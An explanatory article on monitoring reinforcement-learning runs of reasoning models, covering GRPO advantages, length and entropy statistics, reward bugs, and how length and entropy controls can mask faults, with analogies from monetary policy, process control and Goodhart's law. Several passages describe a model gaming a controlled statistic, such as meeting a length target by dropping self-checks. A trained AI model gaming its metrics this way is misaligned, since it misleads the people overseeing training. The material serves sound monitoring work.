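# Monitoring reinforcement learning of reasoning models when response length and entropy are controlled

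## How reasoning models are trained, and why length and entropy are watched

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, sometimes many thousands of words of them, before it gives an answer. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, then usually fine-tune it on worked examples, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and training makes the better-scored attempts more likely. When a program can check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running tests on code, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the wide use of RLVR to OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5.

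A run repeats one training step hundreds or thousands of times, and each repetition takes a lot of compute because the model has to write every attempt in full. People who supervise a run therefore look for signs of trouble in data the run already produces, such as the average length of the model's responses and the entropy of its token choices.

### One training step

Much of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024, or a close variant. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book built around failed training runs, describes the training step. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the current model samples a group of rollouts for each prompt, say eight or sixteen. The system stores the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) it picked. A program scores each rollout, typically 1 for a right final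 answer and 0 for a wrong one. The trainer turns the scores into advantages, adjusts the model's weights, and copies the new weights to the engine that samples the next batch.

The advantage compares a rollout with the other attempts at the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

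If four rollouts score 1, 1, 0, 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1, −1. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, with G − 1 in the denominator, gets ±0.87.) Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, including the tokens of a bad step in a rollout that reached the right answer. A rare success gets a larger advantage. Scores of 1, 0, 0, 0 give +1.73 for the right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all four rollouts score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards such groups and samples replacements.

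*Long-MDR* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a research agent that searches the web, subtracts the mean score of the *other* rollouts from each rollout's score but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For the same four scores, this gives +0.67 and −0.67.

The advantage sets the direction of the update, and the probability ratio limits its size. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. For each token the trainer maximises

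$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

with ε often set at 0.2. Suppose the model sampled a token at probability 0.30 in a rollout with advantage +1. Raising that probability improves the objective until it reaches 0.36, a ratio of 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat and the token contributes no further gradient: this is a clip-high event. In a rollout with advantage −1 the same thing happens on the way down, at 0.24, and is a clip-low event. Clipping does not hold the ratio inside the band. It only removes the incentive to push further. Many implementations also subtract a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, to keep the model near its starting point. *DAPO* leaves that penalty out.

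### Response length and token entropy

Average response length is the plain mean over the N rollouts in a batch, where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in rollout i:

$$\bar L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |o_i|$$

A rollout that reaches the length cap is counted as that long, however much longer it would have run. TRL, a widely used open-source training library, therefore logs the mean length of all rollouts, the mean length of those that ended on their own, and the fraction that were cut off (von Csefalvay, 2026, *The post-training instrument cluster*).

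Token entropy needs a little more work. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token v in its vocabulary, and the entropy at that position measures how widely it spreads them. Token entropy is the average over all positions t in all rollouts i, each answering a prompt q:

$$H = -\frac{1}{\sum_i |o_i|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})\,\ln \pi(v\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})$$

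With a vocabulary of four tokens, a peaked distribution of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17. A flat distribution, with 0.25 on each token, has the maximum entropy of 1.39. The maximum for a real vocabulary of 150,000 tokens is 11.9, but trained models stay far below it because most positions in a sentence leave little choice of token. If nine positions in ten have the peaked distribution and the tenth has the flat one, the average entropy is 0.29, although no single position has that entropy. The entropy shown on a dashboard may also be an approximation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) warns that its logged entropy is not the exact quantity.

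RLVR tends to lower entropy on its own. Reinforcing a successful rollout raises the probability of its tokens, which concentrates the distribution, and a more concentrated model samples fewer alternatives. A rapid fall is called entropy collapse. In one of Verma's runs, a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The rollouts in each group became more alike, and so did their scores, so the advantages shrank towards zero and learning stalled, although the run did not crash.

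### Objective corruption

Objective corruption is a fault in code, data or grading that makes training optimise something other than what its designers intended. The optimiser may work perfectly while this happens, whereas a collapsed run fails even though its objective is correct. The group of four rollouts above can illustrate how small the cause can be.

The reward sign is flipped if someone writes a cost where the trainer expects a reward. For a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the scores become −1, −1, 0, 0 and the advantages become −1, −1, +1, +1, so every update makes wrong answers more likely. The spread of rewards within the group does not change. If the sign flips inside the reward function, before logging, the mean reward starts at −0.5 and climbs towards 0 as the model gets worse, which looks like progress on a chart.

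An answer parser can reject correct answers. The reference answer is 0.5, and the second rollout writes it as a LaTeX fraction. The parser finds no match, so the scores become 1, 0, 0, 0, and the correct solution's advantage falls from +1 to −0.58. Verma treats this as the usual explanation when a mathematics reward is zero for correct answers, and describes a similar failure in which the reward function returns nothing and the trainer records a zero without warning. To avoid the parsing problem, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite competition questions so that every answer in its 17,000-prompt dataset was an integer.

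The loss mask marks which tokens the update should apply to. A search agent's transcript mixes the model's own words with retrieved web pages, and the update should apply only to the model's words. If the mask includes the retrieved text, training teaches the model to recite its sources. Verma describes the symptoms as regurgitated context and falling held-out scores. He also reports a bug in verl, the framework *DAPO* is built on, that treated padding as real text whenever a rollout never produced its end marker. A faulty mask is especially bad for monitoring because any length or entropy average computed with it is also wrong.

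### Why the loss curve says little

A policy-gradient loss does not measure error, unlike the loss in supervised training, which should fall as training proceeds. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a set of notes to its introductory reinforcement learning course, explains that a policy-gradient loss is designed only to have the right gradient at the current weights, on data that those same weights have just generated. It does not approximate performance, even in expectation.

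Group-relative advantages sum to zero within each group by construction. At the first update on a fresh batch, every probability ratio is 1, so each rollout contributes its own advantage to the loss, with the sign flipped. If every rollout carries equal weight and any KL penalty is left aside, the loss is therefore zero whether the model solves a tenth of its problems or nine tenths.

If every token carries equal weight instead, as in *DAPO*, the loss varies with the difference in length between right and wrong answers, which has little to do with skill. If the two right rollouts have 100 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 200 each, the weighted average of the advantages is (200 − 400)/600, and the loss is 0.33. On later updates to the same batch, the ratios drift from 1, and the loss also depends on step size and clipping.

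Von Csefalvay advises practitioners to watch the loss curve only for sudden jumps, and argues that it can fall because a model's attempts have all become similarly mediocre. This is broadly right, but because rewards are divided by their standard deviation within each group, the loss doesn't reflect a shrinking spread until every attempt in a group gets the same reward. Manning's *Improving GRPO for reinforcement learning*, a textbook chapter, keeps the loss as a sanity check and recommends reading reward, length, evaluation accuracy, advantage statistics and entropy together.

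The training reward is a better guide than the loss, but it comes from the grader, which may be faulty. *DAPO* reports that even with a sound grader, final training reward often had little correlation with validation accuracy, and attributes this to overfitting. Held-out accuracy is the measure people want, but it is slow to obtain. Manning's example run computes it every 50 steps, and *DAPO* repeats the AIME competition set 32 times per evaluation to get a stable figure. Length and entropy are useful warning signs mainly because they are available at every step and do not come from the grader.

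### What training teams watch

Later work keeps returning to the four curves plotted in *DAPO*, published in March 2025: response length, reward, entropy, and the mean probability of the generated tokens. The team regarded growing length as room for more complex reasoning, but noted that length can stagnate or fall for considerable periods in a sound run. They read it alongside validation accuracy to judge whether an experiment was deteriorating. Entropy had to stay within a range, because very low entropy meant that the distribution was too sharp and the model had stopped exploring, while very high entropy went with gibberish and repetition. Mean token probability moved in the opposite direction to entropy. The team found that a slow upward trend in entropy went with better performance.

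The training recipe in the same paper also controls length, with a penalty for overlong responses, and entropy, with clip-higher, which raises the upper clipping bound. The recipe therefore influences the length and entropy curves that the paper offers as indicators.

Other teams soon adopted the list. *VCRL* (2025) plots reward, length and entropy under almost the same caption, which also calls them "essential monitoring indicators". *Ring-lite* (2025) names entropy and fluctuation in response length as the two critical factors in the stability of its runs. In its experiments, reward collapsed earlier in models that had gone through more rounds of fine-tuning on long worked solutions, and entropy fell at the same time. This is a correlation from one team's experiments, but evidence of this kind leads people to trust the two measures.

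*JustRL* (2025) tracks mean reward, entropy and mean length over 4,000 steps of training a small model. Length fell from 7,000–8,000 tokens to 4,000–5,000 with no length penalty, under a 16,000-token cap. Entropy moved between 1.0 and 1.6 without drifting, which the paper attributes to clip-higher. The flat stretches in the two curves therefore can't be interpreted the same way, because entropy had a control on it while length was free to move below the cap.

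Lists from 2026 are longer. Verma's dashboard tracks entropy, the mean and spread of reward, KL divergence from the starting model, gradient norm, and the rate of badly formatted outputs. He says these typically move 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks, based on his own small-budget runs. The dashboard omits length, though his catalogue of failures includes rising length with flat accuracy as a symptom. The small-search-agents study logs gradient norm, entropy, loss and KL divergence, plus the shares of rollouts that aborted or ended naturally. Under its all-or-nothing exact-match reward, entropy stayed high while the gradient norm was the lowest of the reward designs compared, so entropy can evidently hold steady even when the training signal is weak.

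Two further results are reasons not to rely too heavily on these panels. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a model on rubric scores, which are softer than verifiable rewards, and the model's validation score fell from 0.795 at step 25 to 0.629 at step 45. KL divergence stayed bounded, format compliance was stable, and length showed no simple trend. Only entropy declined along with the score, and according to the paper, its indicators cannot rule out other errors in the reward. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) deliberately distorted the weights on individual tokens in the loss. The gap between the probabilities computed by the training code and by the sampling engine grew noticeably while entropy and gradient norm still looked normal. All three were abnormal by the time training collapsed.

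### A simple threshold alarm

Monitoring a curve requires a rule for when to raise an alert. *Entropy collapse*, a documentation page for a small open-source tool, describes a simple one. The tool ignores the first 20 steps, then counts consecutive steps with entropy below 1.0. It issues a warning after 25 such steps and a critical alert after 50. Both alerts re-arm if entropy recovers above the threshold, so they can trigger again if it collapses a second time. The page recommends cutting the learning rate fivefold and claims that this "almost always rescues the run", but gives no data to support this.

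Counting steps is sensible because it prevents one noisy step from triggering an alert, but the tool's default entropy threshold is a weakness. Verma suggests a floor ten times lower, with an alert when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. His search agent began at 0.188, so the tool's default settings would have issued a critical alert around step 70 regardless of how the run was going. The *JustRL* run spent its later steps at or just above the default threshold. A usable floor has to come from earlier healthy runs of the same model on the same task, and both sources tell readers to adjust their suggested values.

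Low entropy can also accompany real improvement, when a model has become confident in approaches that work. Verma therefore treats low entropy alone as grounds only for a warning and a saved checkpoint. His rule stops the run when low entropy coincides with a collapsed spread of rewards and held-out accuracy that has stopped rising. Tang and colleagues similarly combined two signs in a real run, a sustained fall in entropy and a plateau in reward. When both appeared, they went back to the checkpoint from step 20, lowered the learning rate and resumed with a stronger entropy bonus, a term in the objective that rewards higher entropy. After that restart, a normal entropy reading is partly an effect of the bonus.

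## Working out what a statistic still shows once training controls it

In Tang and colleagues' restarted run, the entropy curve reflects both the model and the bonus that pushes entropy up, and a chart does not separate the two. The same problem affects any statistic that a training run both logs and controls. Economists and process engineers encountered this problem decades ago, and much of their work applies here.

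### Masking, gaming and filtering

A control can hide a fault by cancelling its effect. This is called masking. Suppose a grading bug gives longer answers higher scores, and the trainer raises a length penalty whenever average length exceeds 8,000 tokens. The bug pushes length up and the penalty pushes it back down, so average length barely changes. The bug still affects every update, and the model may be learning other things that the bug rewards.

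The model can also game the statistic by reaching the required number some other way. In the earlier entropy example, one uncertain position in ten raised the average to 0.29. If the model picks its method at that position, the average describes a model that still considers alternatives. But a model that varies its filler words and always picks the same method could have the same average, and an entropy bonus would reward both equally. This doesn't require any intention on the model's part, because the optimiser takes whatever route raises the objective most easily.

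The third kind of loss occurs when a filter in the data pipeline removes abnormal rollouts before the code computes averages. Suppose 5% of rollouts reach 20,000 tokens and the rest average 8,000. The mean over all rollouts is 8,600, but if the trainer drops the long ones first, the logged mean is 8,000. *DAPO*'s rule of replacing groups with identical scores can have a similar effect. If an answer parser rejects every answer to some type of problem, all of those groups score zero and the trainer replaces them, so statistics computed afterward don't show that the parser is broken.

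Masking raises control effort, and filtering shows up in the discard rate. Gaming may not show up in either, because a model that has found an easy way to comply needs less control. Detecting gaming requires checking another statistic or reading the rollouts.

### A simple feedback model

Let d be the lasting shift that a fault would cause in a statistic if nothing controlled it. Let x be the shift that remains visible and u the control effort, measured in the same units, so that x = d − u. A proportional control pushes back in proportion to the visible shift, with gain k, so u = kx. Solving the two equations gives

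$$x = \frac{d}{1+k}, \qquad u = \frac{kd}{1+k}$$

In a constructed example, a run has a mean length of 8,000 tokens and a step-to-step standard deviation of 200. Without a control, a fault that adds 1,000 tokens would shift the length by 5 standard deviations. With k = 9, the visible shift is 100 tokens, or 0.5 standard deviations, and the other 900 tokens appear in the control effort. A reviewer would have to average about 100 steps to see the shift in length as clearly as in a single step without the control.

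This comparison assumes that the control does not change the 200-token noise. That is reasonable if the noise comes from the random draw of prompts and rollouts, because a control that reacts to the last batch cannot cancel random variation in the next. If the noise were a slow drift, the control would remove much of it along with the fault's effect, and less warning would be lost.

The formula also gives only the settled values. A real control takes time to respond, and a gain of 9 applied in full after a one-step delay would overshoot by more at each step. Suppose the control instead moves 5% of the way towards its intended effort at each step. The visible shift is then 1,000 tokens in the first batch, 550 in the second, 325 in the third and 213 in the fourth, and it eventually settles at 100. An alarm that reacts to one or two unusual steps could catch this shift, but the previous section's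 rule, which waits for 25 consecutive steps, would miss it unless its threshold were very close to the normal value.

Integral control leaves nothing behind. It adds to its effort for as long as any shift remains:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + c\,x_t \quad\Rightarrow\quad x_t = d\,(1-c)^t$$

The effort can stop changing only when x is zero. With c = 0.2, the visible shift falls from 1,000 tokens to 107 after ten steps and to 12 after twenty, while the effort climbs to 1,000 and stays there. Averaging over more steps does not help, because the visible shift does not last.

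OpenAI researchers used a control of this type in an early experiment on training language models with human feedback. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted to hold the KL divergence from the original model at a chosen value, because runs with the same penalty coefficient β and different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different divergences. They adjusted β as follows:

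$$e_t = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

The paper calls this a proportional controller in log space, but β keeps changing for as long as the divergence is off target, so the controller behaves like integral control on the logarithm of β. It is also slow, since β can change by at most 2% per update and needs about 35 updates to double. In the runs with human ratings, the target KL divergence was 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for positive sentiment and 6 for vivid description. A reading of 10 nats late in a sentiment run therefore shows mainly that the controller worked, and the value of β needed to hold it there is more informative.

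### Friedman's thermostat

The best-known version of this problem comes from monetary policy. Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room with no thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of a room with a reasonably good one. The velocity of money, or how often each dollar changes hands, rose sharply in the 1990s and then fell. The Federal Reserve kept money growth to 3.2% a year during the rise and let it reach 7.5% a year during the fall, and inflation stayed low and stable throughout.

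Friedman was praising the Federal Reserve. The economist Nick Rowe gave the warning for people who read statistics, in an example that Washington Monthly reprinted. A passenger who knows nothing about cars watches a driver hold a steady speed on a hilly road. The pedal position and the slope change but the speed doesn't, so the passenger finds no correlation between speed and either of them, and could easily conclude that neither affects speed. In fact both do, and their effects cancel. Similarly, a correlation between money growth and inflation over Friedman's period would understate money's effect on prices.

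When a length control is active, average response length can stay flat either because nothing is pushing it up or down or because the control is offsetting a push. So if a team compares past runs that all used a length control and finds the same average length in faulty and sound ones, it can't conclude from this whether faults affect length. The amount of correction the control applied during each run distinguishes the two cases.

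Rowe's *Did Inflation Targeting Destroy Its Own Signal?* (2015) argues that a central bank that targets inflation makes inflation less responsive and so lowers its signal-to-noise ratio. Rowe points out that inflation gave little warning of the then-recent recession, while nominal GDP, the total money value of output, gave a clear and consistent signal. He presents this as a puzzle that still needs a proper model, so it is weak evidence about economies. Still, the practical idea of keeping at least one statistic that nobody is steering is sensible.

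### Monitoring a process under feedback

Factories face the same conflict. Kramer and Box (1992), in *Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control*, distinguish monitoring a process from regulating it. People who monitor processes have tended to distrust regulation. The engineer John MacGregor suggested in 1988 that one might think of control strategies as "bandaids that hide things that should be improved".

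Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, quote that remark and then describe a General Electric plant that did both jobs at once. The plant made polymer resin in batches, with a target viscosity of 100 in coded units. A control rule set the catalyst for each batch from the previous dose and the latest viscosity reading. The team calculated that, under this rule, a lasting step change in the process would appear in full in the first batch. With their parameter values, 42% of the change would remain in the second batch and 29% in the third, and it would settle at about 26%, which corresponds to k of about 2.9 in the feedback model above.

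They then put a cumulative-sum chart on the controlled viscosity, which adds up deviations beyond a small allowance and signals when the total passes a limit. They designed the chart to quickly detect a lasting output shift of 2.8 units, about one standard deviation. Because of the control, an output shift of that size implies a 10.9-unit shift in the underlying process, which they call dramatic. The chart still detected real faults, including a catalyst valve that left residue in the feed line. Many other signals coincided with thermal events, which led the engineers to discover that the reactors sometimes could not transfer heat fast enough.

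Control engineers often add integral action when they expect step changes, because it brings the output all the way back to target. Vander Wiel and colleagues left it out, at least initially, because they wanted to detect step changes and remove the causes. Someone designing a length or entropy control faces the same choice, and a control that lets the statistic move further from its target leaves more of a change for a monitor to detect.

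The plant also provides the best argument for watching a controlled statistic. On 106 batches from 1988, the team estimated that viscosity would have missed its target by 6.00 units (root mean square) with no adjustment and by 2.96 under the control rule. The control removed about half of the background variation because much of it was slow drift. In the first batch after a fault, the full shift therefore appears against about half the usual background and is about twice as easy to spot. After the control has responded, only a quarter of the shift remains, but against half the background it is still about half as visible as it would be without control. This loss is much smaller than the factor of ten in the constructed example.

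Average length can also drift during training. In the *JustRL* run, it fell by roughly 3,000 tokens with nothing apparently wrong, so without a length control, a shift of 1,000 tokens would be harder to spot than 5 standard deviations suggests. If a control holds length near 8,000 tokens for the whole run, a fixed alarm threshold becomes practical, and a sustained departure from the set value means that the control has broken or reached its limit. For example, if a fault adds 1,000 tokens and the largest penalty the trainer allows can remove only 600, length stays 400 tokens, or 2 standard deviations, above the set value for as long as the fault lasts.

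Vander Wiel and colleagues point out that the control rule need not destroy any information. Because the rule is known, one can reconstruct the viscosity series from the catalyst series, and for practical purposes the reverse also holds. Reconstruction depends on knowing how strongly the control acts, for which they had an estimate of 1.5 units of viscosity per gallon of catalyst. A training team would need to know how many tokens a given increase in the penalty removes, and that number changes as the model learns.

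The early warning also depends on the fault arriving suddenly. A broken sampling engine may change length from one step to the next, but a corrupted reward changes length only as the weights move, usually over many steps. Suppose a fault lengthens responses by another 10 tokens at each step for 100 steps. Under the integral control above, the visible shift never exceeds 50 tokens, a quarter of a standard deviation, although the fault ends up as large as before. If a bug is present from the first step, the run also has no healthy period for comparison. A controlled statistic is therefore a reasonable alarm for sudden failures and exhausted controls, but a poor one for a reward that slowly trains the wrong behavior.

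### Goodhart's law

Feedback explains masking but not gaming. Explanations of gaming usually start with Goodhart's law, which also comes from monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now often restate the law as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The 1975 wording suits monitoring better, since length and entropy were never the goal of training. They are useful because sound and faulty runs tend to have different values, and controlling length or entropy puts pressure on that regularity.

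Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind the law. In the regressional variant, a metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing the highest readings also selects for noise that happens to be high. If the goal and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance, a checkpoint whose reading is 2 units above average is, on average, only 1 unit above average on the goal. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair for monitoring, because measuring the chosen checkpoint again on fresh rollouts removes this selection error.

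The extremal variant matters more. A relationship that holds in the normal range can fail outside it, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that this may happen suddenly and with little notice. For example, a team might add an entropy bonus because a slow rise in entropy went with better performance in *DAPO*, but if the bonus keeps raising entropy, the model can end up producing gibberish.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, an intervention breaks the link between metric and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them directly. The students have learned nothing more, and the grades are now a less useful measure of learning. A control that sets a statistic directly breaks the link in the same way, so masking is an example of this variant.

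Gaming is closest to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which another agent responds to the metric. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" illustrates this with the story, possibly apocryphal, that British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In a training run, the optimiser corresponds to the breeders. If training penalises token count, a model can shorten its responses by cutting repetition or by no longer checking its work, and the length curve looks the same either way.

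Filtering fits a basic setup in which a regulator picks a threshold and keeps only the cases on one side of it. The relationship between length and correctness across all rollouts may not hold among those that pass the filter.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak law, where optimising the metric further does not help the goal, from a strong law, where it harms the goal. They prove that which law applies depends on the distribution of the gap between metric and goal, and that long tails favour the strong law. This suggests that the harm from gaming a length target depends on whether the model can produce rare responses that meet the target but are far worse than their length would indicate, which few teams will know in advance.

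### A sign flip that left the text fluent

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a bug that shows how a control can remove the symptom people would normally notice. They were training GPT-2 models to continue passages of fiction in a given style, using a reward learned from human ratings. The objective for a continuation y of a passage x was

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

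where r is the learned reward, π the model in training and ρ the original model. The second term is the KL penalty, which keeps the text close to natural language. Without it, their models produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

According to the paper, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. A reversed reward normally leads to gibberish. Here the bug reversed the sign of the KL penalty as well, and the model pursued negative sentiment in text that still read like natural language. The paper does not write out the faulty formula, and its description is easy to misread. If both terms of R had simply changed sign, the objective would have been −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays the model to move away from natural language. For the text to stay fluent, the penalty must have kept its normal effect:

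$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)}$$

The bug most likely reversed both R as a whole and the KL term inside it, so the two reversals of the KL penalty cancelled and only r stayed reversed.

The instructions told the human raters to rate sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. Because the reward was reversed, these continuations scored highest, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The authors were asleep while this happened and noticed only when training had finished. They suggest something like Toyota's Andon cord, which would let any labeller stop the run.

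Response length could not have revealed the fault, because the model always generated 24 tokens in these tasks. The KL divergence might not have helped either. In the paper's sentiment runs with human ratings, training held the divergence at 10 nats, although the paper doesn't say whether the faulty run used that setting. The paper publishes no entropy curve for the run, but it says the KL penalty also acts as an entropy bonus, so training also encouraged higher entropy to some extent.

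This is a single incident, described in one paragraph, and it involved a learned reward rather than a program that checks answers. It does not establish how often controls hide faults. It does show that a model can produce fluent text while training on a fully reversed objective, and that the penalty that keeps a healthy run readable can also keep a corrupted one readable. The missing check would have taken little effort, since anyone who had read a few samples during the run would have stopped it.

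### Four kinds of control

How much warning value a statistic loses depends mostly on how the control acts on it. The table sorts controls into four classes and applies each to the constructed fault that adds 1,000 tokens.

| Class | How it acts | What stays visible after it settles | Where to look next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | Changes its strength to hold the statistic at a set value | 100 tokens with proportional control at k = 9, none with integral control | Control effort |
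| One-sided limit | Acts only beyond a bound | Everything up to the bound, little beyond it | Share of rollouts at or past the bound |
| Constant pressure | Pushes with a fixed coefficient | Most of the shift, measured from a new baseline | The statistic itself, compared with healthy runs at the same coefficient |
| Indirect influence | Acts on something else and moves the statistic as a side effect | Unknown until someone measures it | Paired runs with and without the control |

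Holding a statistic at a fixed target, as an adaptive KL coefficient does, removes the most information from it. A one-sided limit hides only changes toward the limit. If average length is 9,800 tokens and a strict limit is set at 10,000, a fault that would add 1,000 tokens raises the average by only 200, while a fault that removes 1,000 lowers it by the full amount. In practice, the limit starts to affect the average earlier, because the longest rollouts reach it well before the average does.

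A statistic under constant pressure still carries information. Ziegler and colleagues saw different KL divergences at the same β, which shows that a fixed coefficient did not force the runs to the same value. Those differences also make it harder to say what a normal value is, so a baseline needs more than one healthy run. The coefficient never changes, so logging it does not help detect a fault. A penalty that grows steeply with length is an intermediate case, because its pressure increases as length rises and it therefore works partly like proportional control.

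Indirect influence is the easiest to overlook because the affected statistic doesn't appear in the configuration file. Clip-higher, for instance, changes a clipping bound, which in turn changes entropy. A control can also belong to different classes for different statistics. The adaptive KL coefficient is a fixed target for KL divergence but an indirect influence on entropy, so a reviewer has to classify each control separately for every statistic on the dashboard.

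## Checking length: penalties, target lengths and length-corrected scores

Length controls fall into all four of these classes, and one run often uses several at once. Teams add them mainly to save compute. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use the term "length inflation" for the tendency of reinforcement learning to make answers longer without a matching gain in quality. For interpreting the length curve, a control's formula usually matters more than its coefficient, because the formula determines whether the control opposes a length fault at all.

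### Limits on the longest responses

*DAPO*'s soft overlong punishment adds a term to the reward that depends only on the length ℓ of the response. The system allows 20,480 tokens and penalises the last 4,096 of them:

$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & \ell\le 16{,}384\\[4pt] \dfrac{16{,}384-\ell}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<\ell\le 20{,}480\\[4pt] -1 & \ell>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

A response of 18,432 tokens is halfway through the penalised interval and loses 0.5. The task reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so this response scores 0.5 if right and −1.5 if wrong. A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one, but it can still score below the group average. In a group with six short right answers, one short wrong answer and one right answer of 20,000 tokens, the long answer scores 0.12 against a mean of 0.64, so training makes the long answer less likely.

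This limits only the long tail, so in a run that averages 8,000 tokens, a general shift of 1,000 tokens still appears almost in full in the mean. Faults in the tail are harder to see in the mean. If an extra 2% of rollouts run to the cap, the mean rises by only 250 tokens, a little over one standard deviation in the earlier constructed example. The number of rollouts at the cap changes far more. *DAPO* samples 8,192 rollouts per batch, so if 0.5% of them normally reach the cap, an extra 2% would raise the count from about 41 to about 205. That increase is well beyond chance variation, even allowing for the tendency of rollouts for the same prompt to run long together.

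A response cut off at the cap usually has no final answer, and by default the grader marks it wrong. *DAPO* treats this as noise, because sound reasoning gets a bad score just for exceeding the cap. It first applies overlong filtering, which drops truncated responses from the loss. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. The soft punishment, added later, raised it from 38% to 41%. Each change was added on top of the earlier ones, so the gains might differ in another order.

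Overlong filtering puts no pressure on the rollouts it removes, so it does nothing directly to discourage a model from repeating itself endlessly. It is also unclear how many truncated responses are sound. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, raised the evaluation cap from 32,000 to 64,000 tokens and found that truncation rates stayed similar. Most responses that ran past the first cap also ran past the second, which suggests they were stuck. A lower cap probably cuts off more good reasoning.

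*HyperCLOVA X THINK* (2025), a report on a reasoning model from the Korean company NAVER, uses both the soft penalty and the filter. With *DAPO*'s numbers, a rollout that ends at 20,400 tokens loses 0.98 in reward, while one that hits the cap is excluded from the loss and so avoids the penalty. In principle, a rollout is then penalized less for hitting the cap than for stopping just short of it, so the share of truncated rollouts needs its own alarm.

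### Penalties relative to the other answers

A fixed limit makes no allowance for problems that need more reasoning. A penalty that Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette proposed in 2025 compares each right answer with the other right answers to the same prompt. As Nohara and colleagues write it, the reward is

$$R=\mathbf 1\{\text{correct}\}\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell-\mu}{s}\right)\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

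where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the right answers' lengths. With α = 0.4, a right answer of average length scores 0.80. One that is a standard deviation longer scores about 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter about 0.89. Wrong answers score 0 at any length.

Doubling every length leaves these scores unchanged, because the mean and the standard deviation double too:

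$$\frac{2\ell-2\mu}{2s}=\frac{\ell-\mu}{s}$$

Adding 1,000 tokens to every response also changes nothing. The penalty has no target length. It favours shorter-than-average answers at every step, however short the average already is, and is limited mainly because answers eventually become too short to be correct.

The strength of the length penalty is constant, so it does not increase when a fault lengthens every response. The added length therefore appears in the mean, on top of whatever downward trend the penalty produces. A fault that shortens responses is easier to miss because the team expects length to fall.

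Nohara and colleagues encountered a fault of the second kind while setting up their experiments. They had copied a batch configuration in which the trainer makes many updates from each batch of rollouts. Response length began to fall, along with scores on AIME 2024 and MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The gap between the token probabilities from the sampling engine and those from the training code had grown substantially. With one update per batch, length rose steadily and scores did not fall. If a length penalty had been active, the drop in length could easily have been mistaken for the penalty working as intended.

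Logging the average penalty doesn't help much in tracking response length, because for correct answers with a roughly symmetric spread of lengths, the average stays near α/2, or 0.2, whether they average 500 tokens or 15,000.

Two other formulas in Li and colleagues' comparison share this blindness to overall scale. In the one they attribute to Kimi k1.5, a right answer receives a bonus that runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest:

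$$S=0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

A wrong answer receives the smaller of S and 0. Their own method, Group Relative Reward Rescaling (GR³), multiplies the task reward by

$$S=\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

where ℓ̄ is the group's average length. With their chosen α of 0.33, a right answer of average length scores 0.75 and one twice as long scores 0.60.

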